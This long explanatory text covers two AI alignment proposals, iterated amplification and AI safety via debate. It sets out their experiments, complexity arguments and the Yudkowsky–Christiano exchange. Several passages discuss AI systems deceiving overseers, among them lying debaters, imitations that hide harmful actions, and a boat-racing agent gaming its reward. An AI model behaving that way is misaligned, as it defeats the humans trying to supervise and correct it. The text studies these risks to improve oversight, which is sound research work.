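1. The program draws a question $Q$ from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and gives it to $H$. $H$ asks a subquestion $Q_1$, and $X$ returns an answer $A_1$. After $k$ rounds of this, $H$ gives a final answer $A$. The program stores the transcript $\tau = (Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
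2. $H'$ trains on the transcripts, learning to predict both the subquestions and the final answers.
3. $H'$ takes the place of $H$ and answers many more questions with the help of $X$. The program keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. $X$ trains on these pairs, learning to give the final answer straight away.

At first $X$ answers at random, so it can't help $H$. $H$ can still answer the easiest questions, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. With $X$'s help, $H$ can then answer slightly harder questions, which $X$ learns to answer in turn. $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ should always be a little better than $X$ alone, and since $X$ is part of it, the target moves whenever $X$ improves.

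Each round splits questions only one level deep, because $X$ answers each subquestion directly, but the levels accumulate over many rounds. If every question splits into three and the process goes ten levels deep, the final model imitates answers built from 59,049 questions at the lowest level. If all goes well, it approximates the work of an exponentially large team of copies of $H$, which is as close as the method gets to HCH. The model learns only to reproduce the team's answers, so it doesn't have to reason as the team would and may find a faster method.

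The appendix to the paper sketches how this might work for two rival transit designs. $H$ asks which is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the question about construction leads to a search for comparable projects. These answers don't determine which design is better, so when $H$ combines them, $H$ must also decide how much a lower cost matters if the cheaper system serves one district badly. $X$ is supposed to learn such value judgments while it learns to forecast costs.

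### The fifth power of a permutation

The simplest task in the experiment shows the whole procedure at work. A permutation $\sigma$ is a reshuffling that sends every number in a range to a different number in the same range. Take the numbers 1 to 6 and let

$$\sigma:\quad 1\to4,\quad 2\to6,\quad 3\to1,\quad 4\to2,\quad 5\to3,\quad 6\to5$$

Applying $\sigma$ to 1 five times gives 4, 2, 6, 5 and then 3, so $\sigma^5(1) = 3$.

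$H$ does not follow the arrows one by one. It has two rules for cutting a power roughly in half, one for even powers and one for odd:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)))$$

For the fifth power, $k$ is 2, and the odd rule gives $\sigma^5(x) = \sigma(\sigma^2(\sigma^2(x)))$. $H$ then works through it:

- $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(1)$. If $X$ has learned its squares, it answers 2.
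- $H$ asks $X$ for $\sigma^2(2)$, and $X$ answers 5.
- $H$ asks for $\sigma(5)$. A single application is a "primitive question", to which the program supplies the correct answer, 3.
- $H$ gives 3 as the final answer.

$X$ now receives the question $\sigma^5(1)$ with the answer 3, and nothing about the steps in between.

The process can start because squares and cubes need only primitive questions, so $H$ gets them right however bad $X$ is. Once $X$ has learned those, $H$ can use it for the fourth to seventh powers, then the eighth to fifteenth, and two more doublings reach 63, the highest power in the experiment. A trained $X$ gives $\sigma^{63}(1)$ directly, while someone applying the rules by hand down to primitive questions would have to look up 63 values.

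Mistakes on easier questions also cause mistakes on harder ones. Suppose $X$ gets 95% of squares right and its errors are independent. $H$ needs two correct squares to compute a fifth power, so it gets about $0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 90\%$ of fifth powers right, and $X$ then trains on data in which one answer in ten is wrong. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild form of this. The amplified system was slightly less accurate at each depth than $X$ was one level down, and $X$ was always less accurate than the amplified system it was copying. In this task the loss of accuracy is temporary, because the higher levels improve as the lower levels do.

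### Five toy tasks

In all five tasks, the model received a set of facts, such as a list of the links in a network, and had to answer questions about them. The facts were new each time, so the model could not memorise answers. The sizes here are the largest the researchers used.

| Task | Question | How $H$ splits it | Queries to $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does $x$ go after $k$ applications of a permutation of 64 elements? | Take half the power twice | 7,000 |
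| Sequential assignments | What is the value of $x$, given 64 definitions such as $x := f(y,z)$? | Find $y$ and $z$, then look up $f(y,z)$ | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of $f$ add up to over all six-bit strings that match a pattern such as `0**1**`? | Replace the first wildcard with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from $x$ to $y$ in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
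| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster of points containing $x$? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask about that | 20,000 |

$H$ was a short program that the researchers wrote for each task, not a person. The last column shows how many times the training process queried it.

Most of the programs are as simple as the one for permutations. The program for shortest paths is more interesting because it improves on a guess. To find the first step from $x$ to $y$, $H$ asks $X$ for a candidate, then gets a second one by either asking $X$ again or picking a random neighbour of $x$. If both candidates are neighbours of $x$, $H$ asks $X$ how far each is from $y$ and keeps the closer one. A model that starts with random guesses therefore gets slightly better guesses to learn from.

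The researchers compared this with supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers to the full questions. Both methods started with problems of size 8 and worked up to 64. Amplification moved to larger problems whenever $X$ matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. It solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than supervised learning. Christiano and colleagues considered this a success because they had not expected to beat a method that was given the correct answers.

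Supervised learning needed tens of millions of labelled examples from an expert, while amplification needed the expert to answer between 6,000 and 24,000 queries about how to split a question and combine the results. The low number of queries is the most encouraging figure in the paper, and the reason for it should apply beyond toy problems. Splitting a question with $X$'s help can't be harder than answering it without $X$, so $H'$ has less to learn than a model that must learn the whole task from labels.

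Iterated amplification took about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning. The program had to call $X$ and $H'$ between three and ten times to produce each training pair, but it used each pair about ten times before discarding it, so generating the pairs took roughly as much computation as training on them. The researchers generated the data on a parallel machine so that training would not have to wait for it. They also had $X$ read each body of facts once and answer many questions about it, which made training about ten times faster.

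### What the experiment left out

The most important simplification that Christiano and colleagues acknowledged was that a program split up the tasks. They wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". The experiments also don't show whether a network could learn the messy decompositions that people would come up with.

The tasks also had known answers, which made the results easy to check, but the method is supposed to work without them. $X$ learned by copying answers, whereas the researchers suspected that many important applications would train $X$ to maximise a reward defined by the amplified system. They could also start with a distribution of questions that already covered every subquestion $H$ might ask. For permutations, they chose the powers so that each level of the recursion came up reasonably often. A designer who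 only had a list of interesting questions about transit systems would first have to work out all the possible subquestions.

The experiment tested whether the training is stable. $X$ learns from a system that contains $X$, and $H'$ has to keep up with the changing answers it receives from $X$. This loop could easily have cycled without improving or amplified its own early mistakes. It did neither, though the researchers helped by generating the answers with an average of recent versions of $X$ instead of the latest version. The result is useful as a finding about a training method, but it provides very little evidence about safety, because the hand-written programs never split a question badly and have no values for $X$ to misunderstand.

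The paper relies on argument to make the case that real tasks can be split. It mainly compares collaborating copies of $X$ to organisations, which often outperform individuals even though their members have conflicting interests. The copies would have no careers to protect, and they could work one after another on tasks that people cannot do in parallel. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because $X$ can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

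### A machine learning paper with a distant motive

The most similar method that *Supervising strong learners* names is Expert Iteration, the approach behind AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's network suggests moves, a search program explores where they lead and picks a better one, and the network then trains to pick that move without searching. The search corresponds to $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$. However, AlphaZero can always determine who won from the rules of the game. Christiano and colleagues presented their contribution as showing that similar training works when the goal is only implicit in how $H$ splits questions and combines answers. They also compared the method with debate, in which the debaters, rather than independent copies of a model, answer the judge's subquestions.

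The paper gives two reasons for wanting training signals for harder tasks. The first is that machine learning could do new things. The second is safety, because designers without a good signal fall back on rough measures like the score that misled the boat-racing agent. The paper cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the worry that a mismatch between such measures and real preferences could make powerful systems dangerous. It returns to long-term concerns in the last sentence of its conclusion.

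In its announcement, OpenAI reversed the emphasis and introduced amplification as "an AI safety technique". It said that the idea was at a very early stage but that the team was publishing it because the approach might scale. The researchers had not yet put a real person in the loop but planned to.

The code that Christiano and Shlegeris wrote to produce the paper's results is also public, but its readme has an unusual warning that other researchers should not expect it to run, that it is not meant to let them reproduce the results, and that nobody will maintain it. Two outsiders later got an adapted version working. By the standards of experimental machine learning, the lack of support for reproducing the results is a real weakness in a paper whose evidence consists of five training curves. It would matter less to someone who saw the experiments mainly as an illustration of a proposal.

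### Can a team understand what no member does?

The strongest objections came before the experiment. Yudkowsky wrote a critique in March 2018, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, published it with Christiano's replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky was responding to the blog posts, and warned that he might have misunderstood them.

Yudkowsky first challenged the idea that many small contributions add up to deep understanding. He compared the amplified system to a huge bureaucracy of people who each live for one day, pass messages to one another, and never see the whole picture. He called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a man who speaks no Chinese but can answer questions in it by following written rules. Searle argued that the man doesn't understand the conversation, whereas Yudkowsky's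 point was that the man has no influence over it and could not use the room to order his favourite dish.

As a test, he proposed Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error without calculating it in full. Suppose every member of the bureaucracy arrives knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day. Yudkowsky could not see how they would ever invent the technique, unless they were mechanically carrying out the steps of a larger program that none of them understood. In that case their good intentions would be no protection, because they could not tell what the program was for.

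Christiano had raised much the same difficulty in *Capability amplification*. He considered a group of people who each have one day, have never encountered calculus, and must produce a very good textbook on general relativity. Nobody can learn the theory in a day, so the group has to write about it correctly without any member understanding it, which he said "sounds like a hard problem."

In his replies, Christiano accepted that a system of aligned parts need not be aligned, and that well-meaning people could end up running a program with aims of its own. But he thought misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, so the plan was to start with weak agents that are free of them, combine the agents in ways that add ability without adding such pressures, and repeat. Whether this is possible depends on whether difficult thinking can be broken into small pieces. Christiano thought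 this was where the two of them disagreed, and that the obvious way to settle it was to find simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and run experiments on them.

The five tasks of October 2018 did not test this. Each copy of $X$ had to answer a smaller question of the same kind as the original, and no concept took more than a day to learn. For example, a person who understands the square of a permutation already has the concepts needed for its fifth power. General relativity is hard to split because a reader has to hold several unfamiliar ideas in mind at once, and nobody has a rule for dividing that into smaller parts.

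### Do good aims survive the copying?

Yudkowsky also doubted the comparison with DeepMind's Go programs. He argued that their training can run indefinitely without drifting because the results of games keep correcting it. He asked Christiano to imagine a network that plays somewhat better Go if it runs for longer. One could train a second network to directly produce the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, run that for longer, and so on. If the original network's judgments stop improving at some point, the whole chain stops improving there too, and there is no outside score to reveal this. On this argument, amplification can do no better than its starting agent would do with unlimited time.

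Christiano agreed, but did not consider this a serious problem, because he expected people to reach good enough answers if they could think for long enough. The argument does show that training without an external objective, which the later paper presented as its main advance, is also a risk. If $H$ consistently makes the same mistake on a certain kind of question, $X$ will learn it and nothing in the training process will flag it. Unlike the random errors in the permutation task, this mistake would not fade with practice.

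Yudkowsky worried more about the other half of the loop, in which $X$ learns to copy the amplified system. He thought imitation was the most interesting feature of Christiano's approach. If you ask a powerful system for a program that solves Rubik's cubes, you can check that the program solves them, but you can't easily check that it doesn't also do something else, such as secretly send out phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because it would write only what that person would write.

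But perfect imitation is extremely hard. Building a machine that plays Go indistinguishably from a particular master is harder than building one that beats him. Yudkowsky thinks a system that could imitate a person exactly would already be a superintelligence, and somebody would have to align it before using it. If the imitation is only approximate, the guarantee may no longer hold, because an imitation that fools a human examiner could still contain anything the examiner would miss.

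Christiano conceded most of the premises. He did not think perfect imitation was plausible and did not intend to rely on it. He expected the copies to "mess up all over the place", but wanted to ensure they failed by being less capable, not by acquiring bad aims. That required informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer produced by amplification can look inside the weaker model and see why it chose an action. It also required techniques for finding the rare situations in which a model would behave terribly. He called both hard problems and said that if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that he was doomed.

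They also argued about how much human work one of Christiano's proposals would take. In an earlier conversation he had suggested training a million different predictors, in the hope that at least one was honest, and checking them against real people wherever they disagreed. Yudkowsky estimated how many checks this might require. Suppose a dishonest predictor moves one millionth of its probability from the honest answers to a harmful one. Each check against a person then lowers its relative odds only very slightly, and a million checks lower them by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes about seven million checks, since $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, and each check takes a person a day of thinking. With a million predictors to screen, he put the total at 14 million checks or more. Christiano thought that better mathematics could reduce this to a handful per bad predictor,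 but by then he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons.

He agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, and added that even a tenfold one would leave the scheme "almost totally doomed", presumably because less careful developers would get there first. By that standard, the doubling of computation his team measured seven months later was good news. But that measurement covered only copying answers on toy problems, without informed oversight or any search for rare disasters.

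Yudkowsky ended by saying that the scheme did not work in its present state, but that he remained excited by Christiano's thinking and that donors should give Christiano as much money as he could use. Christiano called the difficulties legitimate. He thought they would also affect MIRI's more mathematical research, and he preferred to work on them directly. On the evidence available in 2018, Yudkowsky was right that nobody had described a complete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once. His claim that no such version could exist unless one already had an aligned superintelligence rested on untested intuitions about imitation and understanding.

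Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, still counted iterated amplification among the major contenders, along with debate. Hubinger, who worked at MIRI, assessed each proposal partly on outer alignment, which asks whether the training objective is the right one, and partly on inner alignment, which asks whether the trained model adopts that objective. The bureaucracy problem Yudkowsky raised is roughly one of outer alignment, and his problem of imperfect copies is one of inner alignment.

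### Ought's experiments with people

One part of the dispute, whether hard thinking can be split into small pieces, could be tested with groups of people and no machine learning. Christiano suggested in 2016 that studying human teams was probably the most worthwhile experiment for the time being. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took this up under the name of factored cognition, studying when a group can do complex intellectual work if each member sees only a small part of it. Owain Evans explained when he shared the results in January 2020 that the aim was to learn whether amplification, debate and similar schemes were viable.

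Ought (2020) reported an experiment on evaluating arguments. The organisers prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether that step held up. The organisers then combined the judgments to decide whether the claim was true.

The evaluations did no better than chance without a supporting argument, but beat chance across a range of settings with one or two levels of argument. People caught false claims by spotting an implausible step in the argument for them, so a group in which each person saw a fragment could sometimes expose a falsehood that no member had the information to refute alone. Ought described the analysis as exploratory and warned of methodological limitations.

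The experiment gives amplification modest support. Checking an argument that somebody else has already divided into steps looks easier than dividing it oneself, although Christiano had argued in 2016 that this gap was probably superficial, because a group that can evaluate arguments can also build them. A larger limitation is that any participant could have read the review and settled the matter in a few minutes, so nothing in the experiment resembled the textbook on relativity. OpenAI later tried decomposition on another reading task, training language models to summarise whole books by first summarising their parts.

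## AI safety via debate

Iterated amplification relies on a person to ask the right subquestions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that work to an opponent in a debate. A debater earns reward only by winning, so it has an incentive to find the weak point in the other side's case. The paper came out in May 2018, five months before the amplification experiments, and is mostly argument, with one small experiment on images of handwritten digits.

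### The rules of the game

Irving and his co-authors named the debaters Alice and Bob and gave the game five rules:

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's win is the other's loss, and each debater tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

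The judge also needs instructions in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. Neither debater has to defend an assigned side, so both can argue for the truth, and the researchers hoped that training would lead them to do so.

The debaters can learn by self-play, but this takes far more debates than people have time to judge. The plan was to train a reward model on human verdicts, as in the backflip experiment, and have it judge most of the debates. The theoretical proposal therefore includes the empirical method. After training, a user can take a debater's opening answer without running the rest of the debate, because a debater trained against strong opponents should open with an answer it can defend.

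The central claim is that in this game it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting. If the claim held, they hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They also hoped that self-play would then get close to such an equilibrium, and that the debaters would be roughly as capable as systems trained without any safety measures. Christiano had set the same capability condition for amplification.

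### Why one line of argument can be enough

Suppose a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge leans back towards Alice. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more to change the judge's mind. It should not end just because the judge feels sure, since the judge could have felt sure after each of these statements.

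The full case for Bali would cover the beaches, the weather in February, every alternative destination, and the replies to all of these points. It is like a tree that branches with each statement. If each side always had 20 sensible things to say, there would be 64 million different debates of six statements, of which the judge reads only one.

A single debate is informative because both sides could have made different arguments. If Alice knew a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. Her choice is therefore evidence that the objections she passed over were no better, provided she is good at finding them. Irving and colleagues compared this to Go, where an amateur cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can watch a single game, count the score at the end and get some idea of which player is better.

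The rules also have to keep the debate to a single line of argument. A debater wins by refuting any one of the opponent's points, even if the opponent made ten, whereas in competitive debating between people, leaving a point unanswered counts against the speaker. Deciding a debate on one point may feel wrong to a judge. If Bob makes one moving argument and one weak one, and Alice shows that the weak one is misleading, the judge should rule against Bob but may still believe him.

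In the same way, debaters can handle answers that are too long for the judge to read. Irving gave an example in the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). Each debater writes a 300-page book, and one of the books has a subtle, malicious argument buried in the middle. The other debater only has to point to that passage. If debaters can reliably do this, the best opening move is to write a good book.

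### From a judge alone to PSPACE

To find out how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the person with a computer program, $H$. It reads a question $q$ and whatever the debaters have stated, then outputs 1 for true or 0 for false. $H$ must run in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The result depends on how many turns they get:

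| Who speaks | Condition for answering "yes" | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $H(q)=1$ | P | Supervised learning |
| One adviser | $\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$ | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| Alice, then Bob | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | Two-round games |
| Both, for $n$ turns | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,\dots)=1$ | $\Sigma_n\mathrm{P}$ | $n$-round games |
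| Both, for polynomially many turns | The same, with the number of turns growing with $q$ | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

A judge who works alone can settle only the questions that $H$ can answer directly. These make up the class P.

An adviser can supply something that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a judge asked whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90 might try dozens of divisions alone, but needs only one if an adviser names 83. The symbol $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$", so the condition in the table is that some piece of advice would convince $H$. Questions of this form make up NP. The backflip is the corresponding case in machine learning, because people could recognise one but not perform it.

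If Bob can reply, the answer is yes when Alice has a statement $x$ that holds up against every possible reply $y$, written $\exists x\,\forall y$ ("there is an $x$ such that for every $y$"). A chess puzzle has the same form when its solution is a move after which every defence loses. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

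Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate of polynomially many turns solves it. Their proof takes two lines and relies on a textbook result, but an example shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a program with $m$ bits of memory runs for a very long time, and Alice claims that it ends by printing "yes". The memory can be in at most $2^m$ states, so the program must stop within $2^m$ steps or never stop. Alice states what the memory contains halfway through the run. If her claim about the ending is false, then the first or second half of her account contains a mistake, and Bob says which. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After about $m$ rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

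Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE. A computer can determine who wins under perfect play by checking the possible debates one at a time, storing only the one it is currently checking.

### Counting the primes below 16

Irving and colleagues illustrated the method by counting prime numbers. The six primes below 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven.

- Alice says that four of them are below 8. That leaves three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
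- Alice says that one is between 8 and 11, which leaves two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
- Alice says that one of those is 12 or 13, which leaves one for 14 and 15. Bob disputes the one.
- Alice says that 14 is not prime, which leaves 15. Bob disputes 15.
- The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins.

Alice could have hidden the extra prime in another range, but her counts have to add up to seven, so at least one of them must be too high. If she had said six and given the correct count each time, Bob would have had no false number to dispute.

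Four halvings narrow 16 numbers to one, and a hundred do the same for all the numbers up to 100 bits long, of which there are about $10^{30}$. The judge then does some subtraction and tests whether the remaining number is prime, without ever counting the primes.

The debaters' work does not shrink in this way. Bob has to be able to count the primes himself to know which half contains the false count. The best method that Irving and colleagues cited takes time that grows roughly as $2^{n/2}$ for $n$-bit numbers, or about $10^{15}$ steps for 100 bits.

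### What the theorem assumes

The judge in the theorem never makes a mistake, and the debaters always find the best move. People and trained networks don't meet these conditions, so Irving and colleagues described the complexity results as "analogies only". *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a later formal study of the game, likewise calls the connection to PSPACE "a promising analogy".

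The theorem depends more heavily on its assumption about the judge than it may seem to. A judge might know which numbers below 16 are prime, except that he thinks 15 is. If Alice truthfully says that there are six primes, Bob can dispute one range after another until only 15 is left, and the judge will rule against her even though he is right about the other fifteen numbers. This mistake would rarely matter in random spot checks, but it decides the debate because a strong opponent steers towards it. The theorem also allows the designer to choose a judge to suit the problem, whereas human judges come with their existing knowledge and prejudices.

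The theorem therefore shows that a limit on how much a judge can check does not by itself prevent the judge from supervising a much more capable system, but it doesn't show that a person would judge well enough for the honest debater to win.

The halving method works for a simulation in which each step follows strictly from the one before. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose random outcomes that make every step look plausible but lead to an extremely unlikely result. Irving and colleagues knew of no natural way to debate such simulations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced versions of the game that can verify systems with randomness. The original framework had assumed that the honest debater could carry out exponentially many simulation steps. In the new versions, the honest debater needs only a polynomial number,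 even when the dishonest one uses exponentially many.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate in ordinary language, but the language models of early 2018 were too weak. There was also a more basic difficulty. Debate is meant for systems that think better than the judge, and few such systems existed. The researchers therefore tested debaters who knew more than the judge. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. (They also built a website on which people could play a similar game with photographs of cats and dogs.)

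The debaters see the whole image, which is hidden from the judge, and take turns revealing one pixel each until the judge has seen four or six. They may reveal only pixels that are part of the digit, and they can't lie about a pixel's value, but a dishonest debater can pick misleading pixels. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement of the paper, describes a game about an image of a 5. Alice falsely claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. Bob reveals pixels at the top right, where most sixes have nothing.

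The judge was a small neural network that the researchers had trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. They left it unchanged during the debates because training it then would have required the right answers, which debate is meant to do without.

They also decided in advance which debater would be honest and which would lie. This departs from the rules of the game, but it makes the result easier to interpret. If the honest debater wins, honesty was the better strategy for that image, and debaters trained to play well should discover this.

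With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits, and with debate, the honest player won on 88.9% of the test images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These results depend heavily on precommitment, the rule that the liar must name a false digit at the start and stick to it. The liar still had a generous choice. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a loss for honesty if any of the nine lies succeeded. (Because the play was noisy, they averaged three games for each lie. Without the averaging, the honest player won 87.7% and 83.8% of the time.) They also tried the game without precommitment, where any wrong guess by the judge is a win for the liar:

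| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Precommitment helps because the honest player can concentrate on one alternative. Once Alice, the liar, has committed to a 6, Bob only needs pixels that rule out a 6. Without the commitment, she can reveal a few ambiguous pixels first and see which mistake the judge is closest to making. Precommitment is also a reasonable rule, since the full game requires both debaters to state their answers before they argue. But the results without it are easier to compare with the baseline, because the judge chooses among all ten digits in both cases, whereas with precommitment the judge only compares the two digits the players have named.

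Moving second was an advantage. With six pixels and no precommitment, the honest player won 81.5% of the time when moving second and 67.4% when moving first. Precommitment reduced this gap to three percentage points.

The debaters in this experiment chose their moves by search, without any training. For each move, a search program tried 10,000 continuations, used the judge network to score how they would end, and spent more of its tries on the moves that were doing well. Irving later described the debaters as if they had been trained, but according to the paper they only searched. They had unlimited access to the judge, even on the test images. Irving and colleagues presented this as the limiting case of debaters that have learned the game perfectly. The experiment therefore tests whether honesty wins under strong play with this judge. It provides no evidence that self-play would produce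 such strong players, which was one of the further hopes.

The liar won 11.1% of the six-pixel games with precommitment, mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that this happened because players could not reveal empty pixels. For example, a 5 fits inside an 8, and the honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have a line.

### The missing baseline

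The experiment compares debate only with random pixels, and this comparison mixes two effects. A player who can see the image will pick more informative pixels than chance would, which helps the judge whether or not there is an opponent. Debate is also supposed to protect the judge against an adviser who may be lying.

To isolate the second debater's contribution, the researchers could have let a single adviser choose all six pixels, honestly in half the games and dishonestly in the other half, without telling the judge which. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge was right 97% of the time with an honest adviser and 5% of the time with a dishonest one. The average would be 51%, and debate's 88.9% would be a huge improvement. But if the judge was still right 80% of the time with a dishonest adviser, the average would be 88.5%, and the second debater would have contributed almost nothing.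 Both cases are compatible with the published figures. The first is more likely, since a dishonest adviser who controls every pixel should be able to mislead the judge often. Still, the comparison would have been easy to run with the same search program.

It would also have shown how much an opponent hinders an honest adviser. A user with good reason to trust one system would do better to let it choose all the pixels.

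### How debate grew out of amplification

Irving and colleagues wrote that they "found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Explaining this to the Future of Life Institute, Irving said he had worried that amplification would waste too much effort on splitting up questions and would lose to less careful methods. He had also been thinking about training one module to explain an AI's answers and another to explain the explanations, but this seemed to require endless additions. Then AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, showed how strong a system could become through search and play against an opponent. If the first module looked for flaws in answers and the second for flaws in those flaws, the setup became a zero-sum game, which machine learning was good at.

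Christiano may have arrived at the idea of debate earlier, by different reasoning. In the forum thread *AI Safety via Debate*, he said his main argument for debate in 2015 had been that training might never reach an error buried deep in amplification's tree of subquestions. A debater trying to win has a reason to lead training to that error.

PSPACE can be defined by games of polynomial length between two opponents, as in debate, or by recursion of polynomial depth, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller problems, as in amplification. In theory, the two methods should therefore be able to answer the same questions.

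The parts of amplification also correspond to the parts of debate. Irving and colleagues described amplification as three modules: an Answerer, a Questioner that produces subquestions, and a Checker that combines the subanswers. (In the permutation experiment, $H$ was both the Questioner and the Checker.) The Answerer resembles one debater, and the Checker resembles the judge. The Questioner corresponds to the other debater, but it learns by imitating the subquestions people ask, while a debater learns to ask whatever would expose flaws in its opponent's argument.

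This difference matters when people don't think of the right question. Irving's example was a group deciding whether to interview a job applicant. Nobody wants to be racist, but the applicant's name is influencing them. They break the decision into questions about education and experience and never ask whether the name is affecting their answers. Amplification would copy this omission, but in a debate the opponent could win by pointing it out.

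Debate and amplification also differ in how many levels a question needs. Suppose there are 1,024 possible holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names one and Bob names a better one if he can, so two turns are enough. In amplification, the person splits the list in half, then splits each half, and so on for ten levels.

Each method could adopt the other's advantage. Amplification could train its Questioner to catch the Answerer's mistakes, which would introduce self-play. Debate could train its debaters partly on statements written by people, which would make it more like amplification. When Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often wrote about Christiano's ideas, asked on the forum how the methods compared, Irving answered that it was too early to tell how they would differ in practice. Amplification seemed less adversarial because it could use supervised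 learning, but neither he nor Christiano wanted to rely heavily on that.

Dai supported this with an example. To check a new encryption system, somebody has to try to break it. He thought a person using amplification would have to be an expert codebreaker to know how to split up that task, while a debate judge would only have to recognise a successful attack. Christiano disagreed, saying the person could ask for two attempts at the whole task, add a random guess, and keep the best of the three, which amounts to trial and error. He added that this would be dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, since selecting whatever scores best can bring in systems with bad aims. So amplification can match debate here, but only by giving up what had made it seem safer.

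### Worries, replies and the first critics

Irving and colleagues gave ten reasons to worry about their own proposal. The most important ones concern the judge. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion fits what they already believe. If Alice opens with a popular falsehood, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. The paper suggests remedies such as taking a majority vote, giving more weight to better judges, changing the instructions, training people to judge, and working out which questions people judge badly. A majority vote would not help with a prejudice that most judges share. Some of the remedies have support from psychology, but the evidence on another, relieving time pressure, was mixed.

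More generally, they replied that the PSPACE argument implies a threshold of judging ability beyond which only the debaters' own capacity limits debate, and that experiments would have to show whether people are above it. This reply relies heavily on a theorem whose judge makes no mistakes. It would be more convincing with a result about judges who are sometimes wrong, and Irving and colleagues listed such models as future work. The worry is still current, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) takes the pessimistic side.

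A related worry is that people won't understand the debaters. Suppose the question is whether a proof thousands of pages long is correct. Alice names the lemma she thinks is the first mistake, Bob defends it, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference that contains words the judge has never seen. The judge may still be able to tell whether the conclusion follows, much as one can accept that all blurps are green if all blurps are glips and all glips are green. Irving and colleagues expected this to leave readers uneasy. It is close to Yudkowsky's complaint about amplification, that people would be carrying out steps of something they did not understand. When a question is too hard, they wanted the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that nobody could settle the matter in the available time, because they found an honest "I don't know" acceptable but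 thought successful lies could be disastrous.

Training may also be unstable. Both debaters could learn to be honest, then forget how to catch lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them could then start lying again and win. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions didn't. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explains why self-play should become stable.

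Most people's first objection to debate is that training a very capable system to be convincing sounds like training it to deceive. "AI safety via debate" replies that the obvious fix, rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, makes matters worse, because they can then agree on the same lie and neither has a reason to expose it. The paper also points out that ordinary reinforcement learning agents already fool their reward functions, as the boat did. The alternatives do have the same problem, but that doesn't make a persuasive liar less dangerous.

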